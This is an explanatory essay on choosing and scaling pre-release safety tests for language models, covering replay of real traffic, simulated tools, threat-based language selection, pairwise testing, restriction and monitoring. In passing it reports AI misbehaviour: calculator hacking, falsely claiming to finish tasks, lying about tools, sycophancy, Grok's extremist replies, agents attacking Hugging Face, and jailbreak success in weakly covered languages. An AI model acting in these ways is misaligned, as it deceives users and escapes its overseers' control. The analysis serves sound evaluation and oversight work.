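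Changes in what users ask were a smaller problem but still mattered. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though system prompt updates may explain some of this. The researchers concluded that they should probably have sampled only the most recent traffic.

The audit for new kinds of failure has had only one real success so far. The researchers found that their audit of simulated replies would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This was the only new form of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period, and it was fairly common, so it is mostly unknown how well the audit would catch rarer new failures. Still, the audit didn't require anyone to think of calculator hacking in advance, as a hand-written test would have.

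### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding session is much harder to replay than a chat, because a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's researchers used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent runs a command, that model writes what the command would probably have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 took over as the agent, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

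To make its responses more realistic, the simulator could consult:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any temporary fault
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only versions of network services

The researchers showed a model judge a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. Without any of these aids, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

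Even with this improvement, a judge can mistake simulated sessions for real ones when their failure rate is wrong. A more direct check was to replay GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only "just about" within the margin of error. This shows that the simulator can reproduce the behaviour of a model already in use. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder because the model may take a different path through the task, which makes the original session less useful to the simulator.

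### Public conversations as a substitute

The method's appeal is that others can check its forecasts, but only the developer has the private conversations it relies on. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried using WildChat instead, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations and had newer models write the last reply in each.

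Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private data, but still useful. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data. The WildChat forecasts also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the old chats came from models that did not do this.

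Sheahan and Carroll associate six of the behaviours with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that they give for misalignment as a whole, so they probably calculated the two averages differently, and a few very large errors may account for much of the 37. Larger errors on the agent behaviours aren't surprising, though, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

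Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge decide whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error on misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain.

Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long, artificial scenarios to draw out serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. If this agreement holds up, testing common uses may reveal more about rare dangers than its critics expect.

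Sheahan and Carroll also give another explanation, that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as making things up or complying too readily. If so, we can learn little from either ranking about rare, serious failures. They don't know which explanation is right. They also caution that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although replacing it with an older OpenAI model barely changed the order.

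### What the sample leaves out

A sample represents only the traffic it comes from. Apart from the Codex experiment, the main study used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process.

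Leaving out API traffic excludes most of what deployers build. A customer-service bot like the Kenyan phone company's, with its own system prompt and filters, would not appear in the sample, however many customers it had. The results are good evidence about ordinary use of ChatGPT's reasoning models, but not about whether the forecasts would hold in other companies' products. A developer could apply the same method to its API traffic if it were allowed to use the data and could reproduce the deployers' tools and filters.

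Even within ChatGPT, a sample can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. A hypothetical product with 100 million conversations a day would have ten such failures daily. If the failure is a rude reply, this hardly matters, but if it is help with a weapon, it could matter more than everything else in the sample. This is one reason a configuration's share of traffic is not the same as its share of risk.

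Past conversations may also fail to test a new model's abilities. If a release adds a tool that lets the model make payments, no earlier user will have asked it to pay for anything, so sampling more old conversations won't help.

OpenAI presents representative testing as a complement to adversarial tests, red teaming and targeted work on rare risks, all of which it says remain necessary. For rare failures, its researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimated rate for the extra weight. This would keep the estimate tied to real use while putting more of the effort into dangerous cases, much as Musa did for critical operations. Someone would first have to define which conversations count as risky, and that can't be decided from traffic figures alone.

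## The case for choosing tests by threat

Testers who choose by threat decide which conversations are risky by working backwards from a harm. For a coding agent, the harm might be an accident, such as a company losing its customer records, and testers would work back through the mistakes that could cause it. But the case for this approach is strongest for deliberate misuse.

### Attackers choose their configuration

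Ordinary users end up in a configuration for reasons unrelated to safety, such as where they live or what software their employer bought. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try different configurations, and one success may be enough. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model complies with 0.1% of harmful requests in English and 30% in a language with one ten-thousandth of the traffic. That language adds about 0.003 percentage points to a traffic-weighted average, too little for a developer to notice, but an attacker who finds it will succeed about three times in ten.

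Past traffic is also a poor guide to this danger because few people are both willing and able to do catastrophic harm, and those few may not have used the product yet.

The argument assumes that attackers are good at finding weak configurations. Someone who gives up after two refusals in the chat app tries only the most popular configuration, which traffic-weighted tests cover thoroughly. So testers need to understand the likely attackers as well as the model.

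Security teams that test computer networks already choose their tests by modeling the goals, resources and habits of particular kinds of attacker, partly because there are far too many possible weaknesses to test them all. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends the same for AI, where red teams often skip this step. An attacker profile might describe a small criminal group that can program a little and wants to break into company networks. Testers would then ask which products the group could access, which languages its members write, what tools they have and how many attempts they could make.

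A well-aimed attack also makes a clean result more informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers an attack with a 90% chance of working on a dangerous model and a 10% chance of working on an acceptable one. The attack is therefore nine times as likely to fail on the acceptable model. If testers instead used a fixed set of prompts, with the dangerous model failing on one in 1,000 and the acceptable one on one in 2,000, they would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence.

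Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, chose these rates for illustration. Real red teams rarely know their own rates, and the calculation depends on both. If an attack works on 90% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones, its failure is not evidence that a model is safe or unsafe.

### The Frontier Model Forum's criteria and tiers

The Frontier Model Forum applied this approach to languages in its brief of 7 July 2026 on weapons and advanced hacking. It wants threat models to drive the design of tests, and it lists what developers should consider when they choose languages:

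- how many people speak the language
- whether it adds to the range of language families and scripts
- whether it is a low-resource language
- threat activity in the region
- how likely attackers are to exploit weaker safety coverage in it

The Forum doesn't say how to weigh the factors on its list, so two developers could follow it and choose different languages. The list also includes the number of speakers, so the approach keeps part of the reasoning for testing common uses.

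Since nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get a full set of evaluations, some additional languages a basic set, and low-resource languages a "minimum safety floor" and some targeted research. Scarce data counts as a reason to test a language, but the Forum also lists available resources among the criteria for the top tier. A language could therefore get the least testing for the same reason that its safeguards are likely to be weak.

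The Forum partly deals with this by setting a lower threshold for including a language in jailbreak tests than in full capability tests. It argues that attackers can exploit any language, even one with little ordinary use.

The Forum also wants testers to measure uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the model than with the resources they already have. This matters for rare languages because a model may fail to refuse but still write something too garbled to use. An answer that adds little risk in one country may also be a real help in another with weak controls on biological materials. Some technical knowledge is available mainly in languages other than English, according to the Forum, so English-only tests could underestimate what a model can provide. This makes it less likely that one test in the strongest English setup will cover every other language.

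The brief proposes these criteria and tiers but includes no experiment on whether developers who use them find more dangerous failures than those who choose languages some other way. The Frontier Model Forum is also an industry body, whose member firms fund it through fees and have representatives on its operating board, according to its *Our mission* page. Those firms would bear the cost of a stricter standard, which is a reason to want outside evidence that the lower tiers are good enough.

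### Spanish and Amharic

Suppose a developer gets 8% of its conversations in Spanish and 0.02% in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia. A traffic-weighted sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 800 in Spanish and 2 in Amharic. The Forum's criteria give a more mixed picture.

| Criterion | Spanish | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Hundreds of millions | Tens of millions |
| Family and script | Close to French; Latin letters | Related to Arabic; its own script |
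| Text for training and testing | Plentiful | Scarce |
| Regional threat activity | Differs by country and type of harm | Differs by type of harm |
| Likely exploitation | Probably lower | Probably higher, if safeguards are weaker |

The two rankings mostly agree for capability tests, with Spanish in the top tier and Amharic probably in the lowest. They differ for jailbreak tests, where Amharic's script and scarce data are reasons to suspect a gap in the safeguards, so it might deserve at least as much attention as Spanish.

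A developer can use the number of Amharic speakers to learn something about local attackers who would write in Amharic anyway. The number is much less useful for assessing attackers elsewhere who switch to Amharic, using translation software, because the model refused in English. Regional threat activity has the same limitation. The risk from outside attackers depends on how weak the model's safeguards are in Amharic.

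The last criterion is somewhat circular, because a developer has to test a language to find out whether it is worth testing. The natural solution is to run a cheap screening test in as many languages as possible, then have experts work on those in which the model does badly. How often screening would find a serious gap depends on whether safety in English carries over to other languages.

Social media companies have chosen languages by risk before. In *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (2021), Facebook described its measures for elections and unrest in India, Myanmar and Ethiopia, and said it was proactively detecting hate speech in seven languages, including Amharic, Oromo and Burmese. Oromo probably wouldn't make such a list on its number of Facebook users alone. However, this is Facebook's own account, and listing languages doesn't show that detection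 worked well in them.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

A threat model contains only the harms that somebody thought of. It's hard to imagine a security expert predicting ChatGPT's calculator hacking, for example. Testers can also miss a harm they did foresee. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's results can depend on its members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model has.

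One reply is that red teams don't have to follow a script. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says that testers often use red teaming to find examples of unexpected failures, without trying to measure their frequency. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends frequently updating attacker profiles with records from the system itself. Both practices help, but open-ended searching still depends on where people think to look.

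Software engineers have a method that relies less on anyone's imagination. In pairwise testing, they choose a small set of tests that covers every pair of settings at least once. Here is a simple case with three settings that have two values each:

| Test | Language | Web search | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Off | Off |
| 2 | English | On | On |
| 3 | Swahili | Off | On |
| 4 | Swahili | On | Off |

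There are eight possible combinations, but these four tests include every pair of settings, such as Swahili with search on, or search on with the filter on. The reduction in tests grows quickly with more settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) describes a control system with 20 sensors that can each show 10 values. It has $10^{20}$ combinations, but 180 tests can cover all the pairs.

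The method works if most failures depend on only one or two settings. In a NASA database that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, 67% of failures were triggered by a single value, and 93% by one or two. But when they tried the method on part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with planted faults, pairwise tests found only 53% of the faults, while tests covering combinations of up to five settings found them all. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for very strong assurance, but doesn't guarantee that this will find every defect.

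The four tests in the small table would miss the earlier example of a filter that fails only when a Swahili user asks about a web page, because none of them combines Swahili, search and a working filter.

### Pairwise testing for language models

The earlier count of 2,457,600 configurations came from 40 languages, 5 products, 4 levels of reasoning effort, 3 conversation lengths and 10 tools that can be on or off. Each language has to appear with each product, so pairwise testing needs at least

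$$40 \times 5 = 200$$

tests. A careful arrangement can fit all the other pairs into the same 200. Each language appears five times, which is enough to include its four effort levels, three lengths and both positions of every tool. At 1,000 prompts per configuration, the total is 200,000 responses instead of about 2.5 billion. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 800 configurations, and every combination of four at least 2,400.

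The method is less suited to language models than these manageable numbers make it look. A software fault that depends on two settings will usually appear whenever both are present, so one test can reveal it. A language model might fail in only one out of 100 conversations under the same settings. To have a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once, testers need 299 independent conversations in that configuration, or about 60,000 across all 200 configurations.

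Free text is a bigger problem because pairwise testing needs a list of values for each setting, and nobody can list every system prompt. Testers could write 10 typical prompts and treat them as 10 values, which would raise the minimum to 400 configurations. But a good result for one customer-service prompt in Swahili may not hold for the next company's prompt. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) explains that prompts and sensor readings are both inputs, but a prompt also changes how the program behaves.

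Pairwise testing also treats every pair as equally worth testing. *TestifAI* (2026) criticises earlier uses of the method in deep learning for seeking variety and coverage without modelling how combinations affect a system's behaviour.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured how often testing changes separately misses failures that appear when they are combined. They gave four small models questions about images, then altered the image, the wording or both, for example by blurring a photo and adding typing mistakes. Each question had 40 versions with one kind of change and 400 with both. Of the questions they answered correctly in the original and all 40 single-change versions, the two Qwen models got 26% and 29% wrong in at least one combined version, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed.

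A developer who varies one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings. Even rare interactions can affect a large share of requests if each request involves enough combinations of settings.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of spending 25 further tests on each question. Pairwise sets found 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models, and starting with the most severe changes found 65% and 68%. Ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80%. These experiments measured correct answers rather than safety, and the largest model was far smaller than frontier models. Still, they support part of the threat-based view, because targeting likely failures worked better than covering every pair evenly. The best ordering relied on records of past failures, though, so the result doesn't show that experts could do equally well by imagining attackers.

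A developer could combine the two methods by using the 200 configurations to spread its tests across languages, products and tools, and using threat models to write the prompts and decide which configurations get extra attempts. It would then have some chance of finding a weak combination that no expert had predicted.

### The shortage of qualified testers

The Forum says weapons and hacking tests in each language need people with both native fluency and deep technical knowledge. To grade a chemistry answer in Amharic, for example, someone has to read the language and probably needs training in chemistry to tell whether the answer would help anyone. A chemist and an Amharic speaker could work together, but both would have to see material that developers keep secret. Export controls may restrict who can handle that material, and it could leak through any outside translator or translation service.

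Testers for everyday harms are easier to find. The Forum cites a challenge organised by Singapore in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at the research lab Cohere For AI that paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful test prompts. These speakers also marked whether people everywhere would recognise the harm or whether it depended on local culture and history.

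Machine translation is cheaper, and developers can use it for many more languages. But Peppin and colleagues warn that a harmful prompt can lose its harmful meaning in translation. The tester then records a success when the model has only answered a harmless question. For a general test of writing quality, their lab used 250 human-written prompts in each of 7 languages and 200 translated prompts in each of 101. Developers could divide safety testing in a similar way, using translated prompts for screening and scarce experts for the languages where screening finds problems.

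Translation also can't add questions that the English test left out. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India. A translated Western health test may not include the questions Indian users would ask about it. They describe Samiksha, an evaluation that drew on Indian community health workers, who know what words people use and how they look for information. The Forum thinks government AI safety institutes could bring together native-speaking experts for the more sensitive tests. That could reduce duplicated effort between companies, but the institutes would recruit from the same small pool of experts.

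### Small language communities

Tiers give some people less protection because of the language they speak, and the gap can be large, as it was at Facebook. Platformer's *The tier list* reports that Facebook sorted countries into tiers at the end of 2019 and put Brazil, India and the United States at the top, with "war rooms" that monitored the network continuously. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that only eight countries made the priority list.

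Extra attention can also harm a community. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) quotes an internal document in which Facebook admitted to "incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic" and limiting users' political speech. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by responding to a regional threat with filters that also block news, history or ordinary political questions. Testers would miss this if they looked only for harmful answers, so they also need to count wrongful refusals.

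One argument for tiers is that, without them, most languages would probably not be tested at all. Bhatia and colleagues report that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. In February 2026, leading AI developers endorsed commitments in New Delhi to strengthen testing in under-represented languages (Fortune, 2026), but the commitments are voluntary.

Choosing tests by threat can also give a small language more tests than choosing by traffic would, but those tests may not help its speakers much. A jailbreak test in Amharic mainly protects the possible victims of an attack, who could live anywhere. It doesn't check whether an Amharic speaker gets sound advice about combining two medicines. A developer that takes its testing floor seriously has to include ordinary questions like this too.

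The Forum doesn't specify how many tests the floor requires or what failure rate would be acceptable. A modest version wouldn't need much computing, since 200 prompts in each of 100 languages would require 20,000 responses, a tenth of the number in the pairwise plan. In a language with a 3% failure rate, 200 prompts would almost certainly produce at least one failure. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance would be only about 18%. Speakers of each language would still have to check the translations and a sample of the grades, and for many small languages, finding those speakers would be the hardest part.

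## The case for restricting and monitoring what was not tested

A developer that can't find enough Amharic speakers to test a model properly could choose not to offer it in Amharic. Supporters of restriction and monitoring apply the same reasoning to every untested configuration. They argue that if tests before release can cover only a tiny share of configurations, choosing a better share won't make the rest safe. They want developers to limit what they release and monitor how people use it, and deployers to test the products that only deployers can see.

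Under restriction, people can't use an untested configuration until somebody shows that it is acceptable, whereas normally they can use it unless somebody finds a problem. Restriction also depends less on predicting what will go wrong. For example, a model with no connection to a payment service can't misuse one in any language, including in ways that no tester imagined.

### Operational design domains

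Makers of self-driving vehicles can't test every combination of road, weather and traffic either. They state an operational design domain (ODD), which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines as the operating conditions a driving system is designed for. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle limited to a set area, daylight and speeds up to 25 mph. Industry and government now broadly accept the concept, according to NIST's *Operating Envelope Specification supports automated driving safety measurement*.

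The operational design domain makes testing more manageable. Nobody can list every driving situation, so *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires tests to cover the essential scenarios within the stated limits. The maker has to show that the 25 mph vehicle won't drive on a motorway at night, but not that it would be safe there.

Suppose that a share $w$ of requests to an AI product falls inside its domain, where the model fails at rate $f_{\text{in}}$. Outside the domain it fails at rate $f_{\text{out}}$, and the restrictions let through a fraction $\ell$ of the outside requests. Failures as a share of all requests are then

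$$F = w f_{\text{in}} + (1-w)\,\ell f_{\text{out}}.$$

If $\ell$ is zero, the second term disappears however large $f_{\text{out}}$ is, so the developer doesn't need to measure $f_{\text{out}}$. In an invented example, 95% of requests are inside the domain and fail 0.01% of the time, and the other 5% fail 2% of the time. Without restrictions, the overall failure rate is about 0.11%. Restrictions that stop 99% of outside requests reduce it to about 0.01%, but those that stop only half reduce it to about 0.06%. The developer therefore still has to test the restrictions.

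*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes ODDs for general AI systems, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. It argues that waiting until someone can evaluate a model for every conceivable task would be unproductive and contrary to normal safety practice. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, defines a system's ODD by permissions as well as physical conditions. For example, a robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor even though hospital policy forbids it at certain hours. Any safety guarantee lapses once the system acts outside its ODD.

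The comparison works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, from iTeh Standards, describes an international standard under which a fully automated "level 5" vehicle has an unlimited ODD because it can operate everywhere. A chatbot offered for almost any task is in a similar position. The comparison better fits a product with one purpose, like the Kenyan phone company's bot.

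Even then, it can be difficult to define which inputs are permitted. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives an easy case, in which someone sends a cake recipe to a bot for fixing internet connections, but warns that the task is often not trivial. A car can check its speed and the time, but a billing bot has to work out from the wording whether a message is about billing. A customer who writes that he has lost his job, can't pay and sees no point in going on is writing about billing, but he may also be suicidal.

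### Staged access and GPT-6 Astra

AI developers already restrict some models by releasing them to a few customers first, withholding features or refusing certain requests. OpenAI combined these methods for Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) reports that the model reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

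Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the version for general release can find and fix security problems in code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attack works. OpenAI planned to give the advanced functions to a small group of testers, then to more security workers through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts considered higher risk.

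In one test of the previous model, almost all refusals came from the model's training rather than from system-level filters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, while the Daybreak Blue version, without the system-level filters, answered 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model that OpenAI trained to refuse less, answered 95%. Trained refusals help cover untested configurations because they stay with a model when a deployer puts it in a new wrapper, although they may not work equally well in every wrapper. The filters might still matter more against people who disguise their requests.

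A trained refusal is less reliable than a missing tool. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse isn't the success rate of real attacks, because those requests would still have to get past the product's other safeguards. But the dangerous functions are clearly still in the model that the public uses.

Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some defensive security work, and even some work with no obvious connection to security.

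Limiting access by user also requires knowing who the user is. Common Sense Media (2026) tested xAI's Grok with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. The website didn't check ages, and the mobile app asked users to report their own, so any protection for teenagers could easily fail to apply to them.

### Why languages and prompts are harder to restrict than tools

A developer can withhold a tool in ordinary code. If nothing connects the model to a payment service, no prompt can make a payment go through. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of run before deciding whether to restore it. OpenAI could take these steps without knowing which prompt had led to the attack.

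Tool restrictions can fail when an agent still has a very general tool. For example, an agent without a payment tool can still buy things if it has a web browser and the user's saved card.

There is no equivalent switch for a language, because a model learns its languages together during training. The developer could put a language detector in front of the model, but detectors can struggle with short messages, mixed languages and unusual scripts. A user could also write in English and ask for a reply in the blocked language. Blocking a language would also take the service away from its speakers, including people with no good alternative. A less drastic option is to allow ordinary chat in an untested language and withhold the riskier tools, although this still relies on the detector.

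System prompts are even harder to restrict, because the developer can't list all the acceptable ones. The developer could make deployers fill in an approved template, but many would then lose the flexibility they pay for. It could also scan prompts for forbidden instructions, but a scan would rarely catch harmless-looking instructions that have unexpected effects.

Deployers have similar trouble when they use a prompt to restrict their own product. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave 20 open-weight models specific purposes and tested whether they accepted suitable requests and refused unsuitable ones. The best model scored just under 80%, and Llama-3 scored about 24%. These scores combine acceptance and refusal, so they don't show what share of off-topic requests each model refused. Newer models may do better, but a deployer still shouldn't expect "answer only billing questions" to work as reliably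 as leaving out a tool.

Users can remove these restrictions from an open-weight model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the developer's filters or retrain it to refuse less. A licence that forbids this doesn't prevent it. The developer's last effective restriction is its choice of what to publish, so it has to rely much more heavily on tests before release.

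### What monitoring can detect

A monitoring system records some of what a model receives and does, then checks it for signs of trouble. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that sort text or actions into categories, on Astra's reasoning and actions. If they detect possible unauthorised activity, they stop the task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action, but through the API the task just ends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this monitoring covers all outside use of Astra with tools and requires significant computing power.

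OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a small team of human reviewers who read conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may contact the police if the threat is imminent.

When harmful conversations are rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false. Suppose that 10 out of a million conversations are seriously harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will catch 9 harmful conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. A developer that stops every flagged conversation will interrupt about 1,000 harmless ones. If the developer waits for a person to review each flagged conversation, the harm may happen before the review.

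Classifiers also detect only the kinds of content they were built to find. When OpenAI's filters wrongly let content through, it was usually because a classifier rated the content as less serious than it was.

What a developer can see depends on where the model runs. Contracts differ, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What it can change after release |
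|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Prompts, conversations and user ratings, subject to privacy settings | Everything, for all users |
| Its API | Text sent to and from the model, subject to limits on storage | The model and its own filters, but not the deployer's software |
| Another company's cloud | Whatever the cloud company agrees to share | New versions, once the cloud company installs them |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing |

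Privacy settings can limit what a developer sees of how its own product is used. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an announcement by xAI that it had turned off default data retention in its coding tool, Grok Build, in July 2026 and was deleting the coding data it had kept. Users can also run the tool entirely on their own computers. This is good for people with confidential code, but it leaves xAI with much less evidence about failures. If a conversation is processed on xAI's computers, a classifier can still check it as it happens, but nobody can search it later for problems the classifier missed.

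The damage from a failure depends on how long it takes to notice and fix. If a product has 10 million conversations a day and a new fault affects one in 10,000, each day of delay means another 1,000 failures. The fix can be fast for a hosted model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June. Nobody could suspend downloaded weights like this. Speed also helps much less with severe harms, since withdrawing a model doesn't remove weapon instructions that someone has already copied.

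### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a fairly good argument for monitoring. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something impulsive.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experts tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use.

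None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some experts thought the model seemed slightly off, but the automated results were good and users in the A/B test liked the model, so OpenAI released it.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users widely reported excessive flattery and support for delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came about three days after the rollout began, and the full one about five days after. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

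Real use revealed a problem that the automated tests had missed, and OpenAI corrected it quickly. But the A/B test, which was also real use on a small scale, had given a misleading result because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. Releasing a model gradually won't help if the developer tracks a metric that doesn't reveal the problem.

Better testing before release might also have caught the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its testers had noticed something odd. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem when combined.

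### Grok's added instructions

On 8 July 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X praised Hitler and wrote antisemitic messages. xAI traced this to the wrapper, saying in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) that a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to repeat extremist views from the same thread.

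xAI says it normally tests a new model by itself and then as the finished bot on X, with its system prompt and tools. It did not report testing the bot with the old instructions added, and it said other services using its models were unaffected. So a test of the underlying model or of the previous day's finished bot would probably have missed the fault.

xAI's staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and the company disabled the bot that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. Users noticed too. CBS News reports that several pointed out that Grok had misidentified someone and seemed to be relying on far-right troll accounts, and that it continued making antisemitic comments after acknowledging the error.

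xAI's explanation may be incomplete. NPR, in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), connected the behaviour to a different instruction, which xAI had added to the system prompt over the preceding weekend and removed on the Tuesday. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". If that line contributed, the risky configuration was live for days rather than 16 hours. Outsiders can't easily check xAI's account of its testing either. When the company released its next model, Grok 4, that month, it claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details, as Nolan (2025) reported.

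Public access made this failure easier to find, since far fewer people would have seen the same fault in a company's private chatbot. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues point out in *Grok in the Wild* that earlier research on how people use language models looked at private conversations, whereas Grok's replies on X are public. xAI also publishes system prompts. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 users spotted an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and that xAI removed it.

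### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in "common, short exchanges" than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer that violated its safeguards.

OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update shows that the company had been testing answers about suicide before releases, but not how long the test conversations were. OpenAI later described simulated long conversations about mental health as a new evaluation method, which suggests that its earlier tests covered such conversations poorly.

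The company also doesn't say who first noticed the problem, only that it had learned about it over time. It published the statement after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. If those cases prompted the company to act, monitoring caught the failure too late to help the people involved.

There was no quick correction, because OpenAI had no earlier model to return to that was known to be free of the problem. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced plans for the next 120 days, including sending sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* later reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and it covers sensitive conversations in general,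 not only long ones.

In 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, but still described recognising risks that emerge over time as a difficult, long-term challenge. Results from September 2026 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in long conversations about self-harm show that other developers have the same trouble.

Developers can undo a bad update in days if they have a good earlier version, but a weakness present from the start can take years to fix. For some configurations, the only fast remedy is to restrict them. OpenAI could have limited the length of conversations about suicide, for instance, but cutting off a distressed person would also carry risks.

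### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

This approach gives deployers much of the responsibility for testing, but European law requires only some of them to test. The EU AI Act uses different terms. A company that builds a product on another company's model and offers it under its own name is the "provider" of an AI system. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work. A European phone company that builds a bot and runs it for its own customers would normally be both.

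The Act's main testing duties, which don't apply yet, concern high-risk uses such as screening job applicants or assessing people for credit. Once they apply, the provider of a high-risk system will have to test it, manage its risks and monitor it after release. The organisation using the system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs under the organisation's control for at least six months and report serious incidents. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or adapts another system for a high-risk use, takes on the provider's duties.

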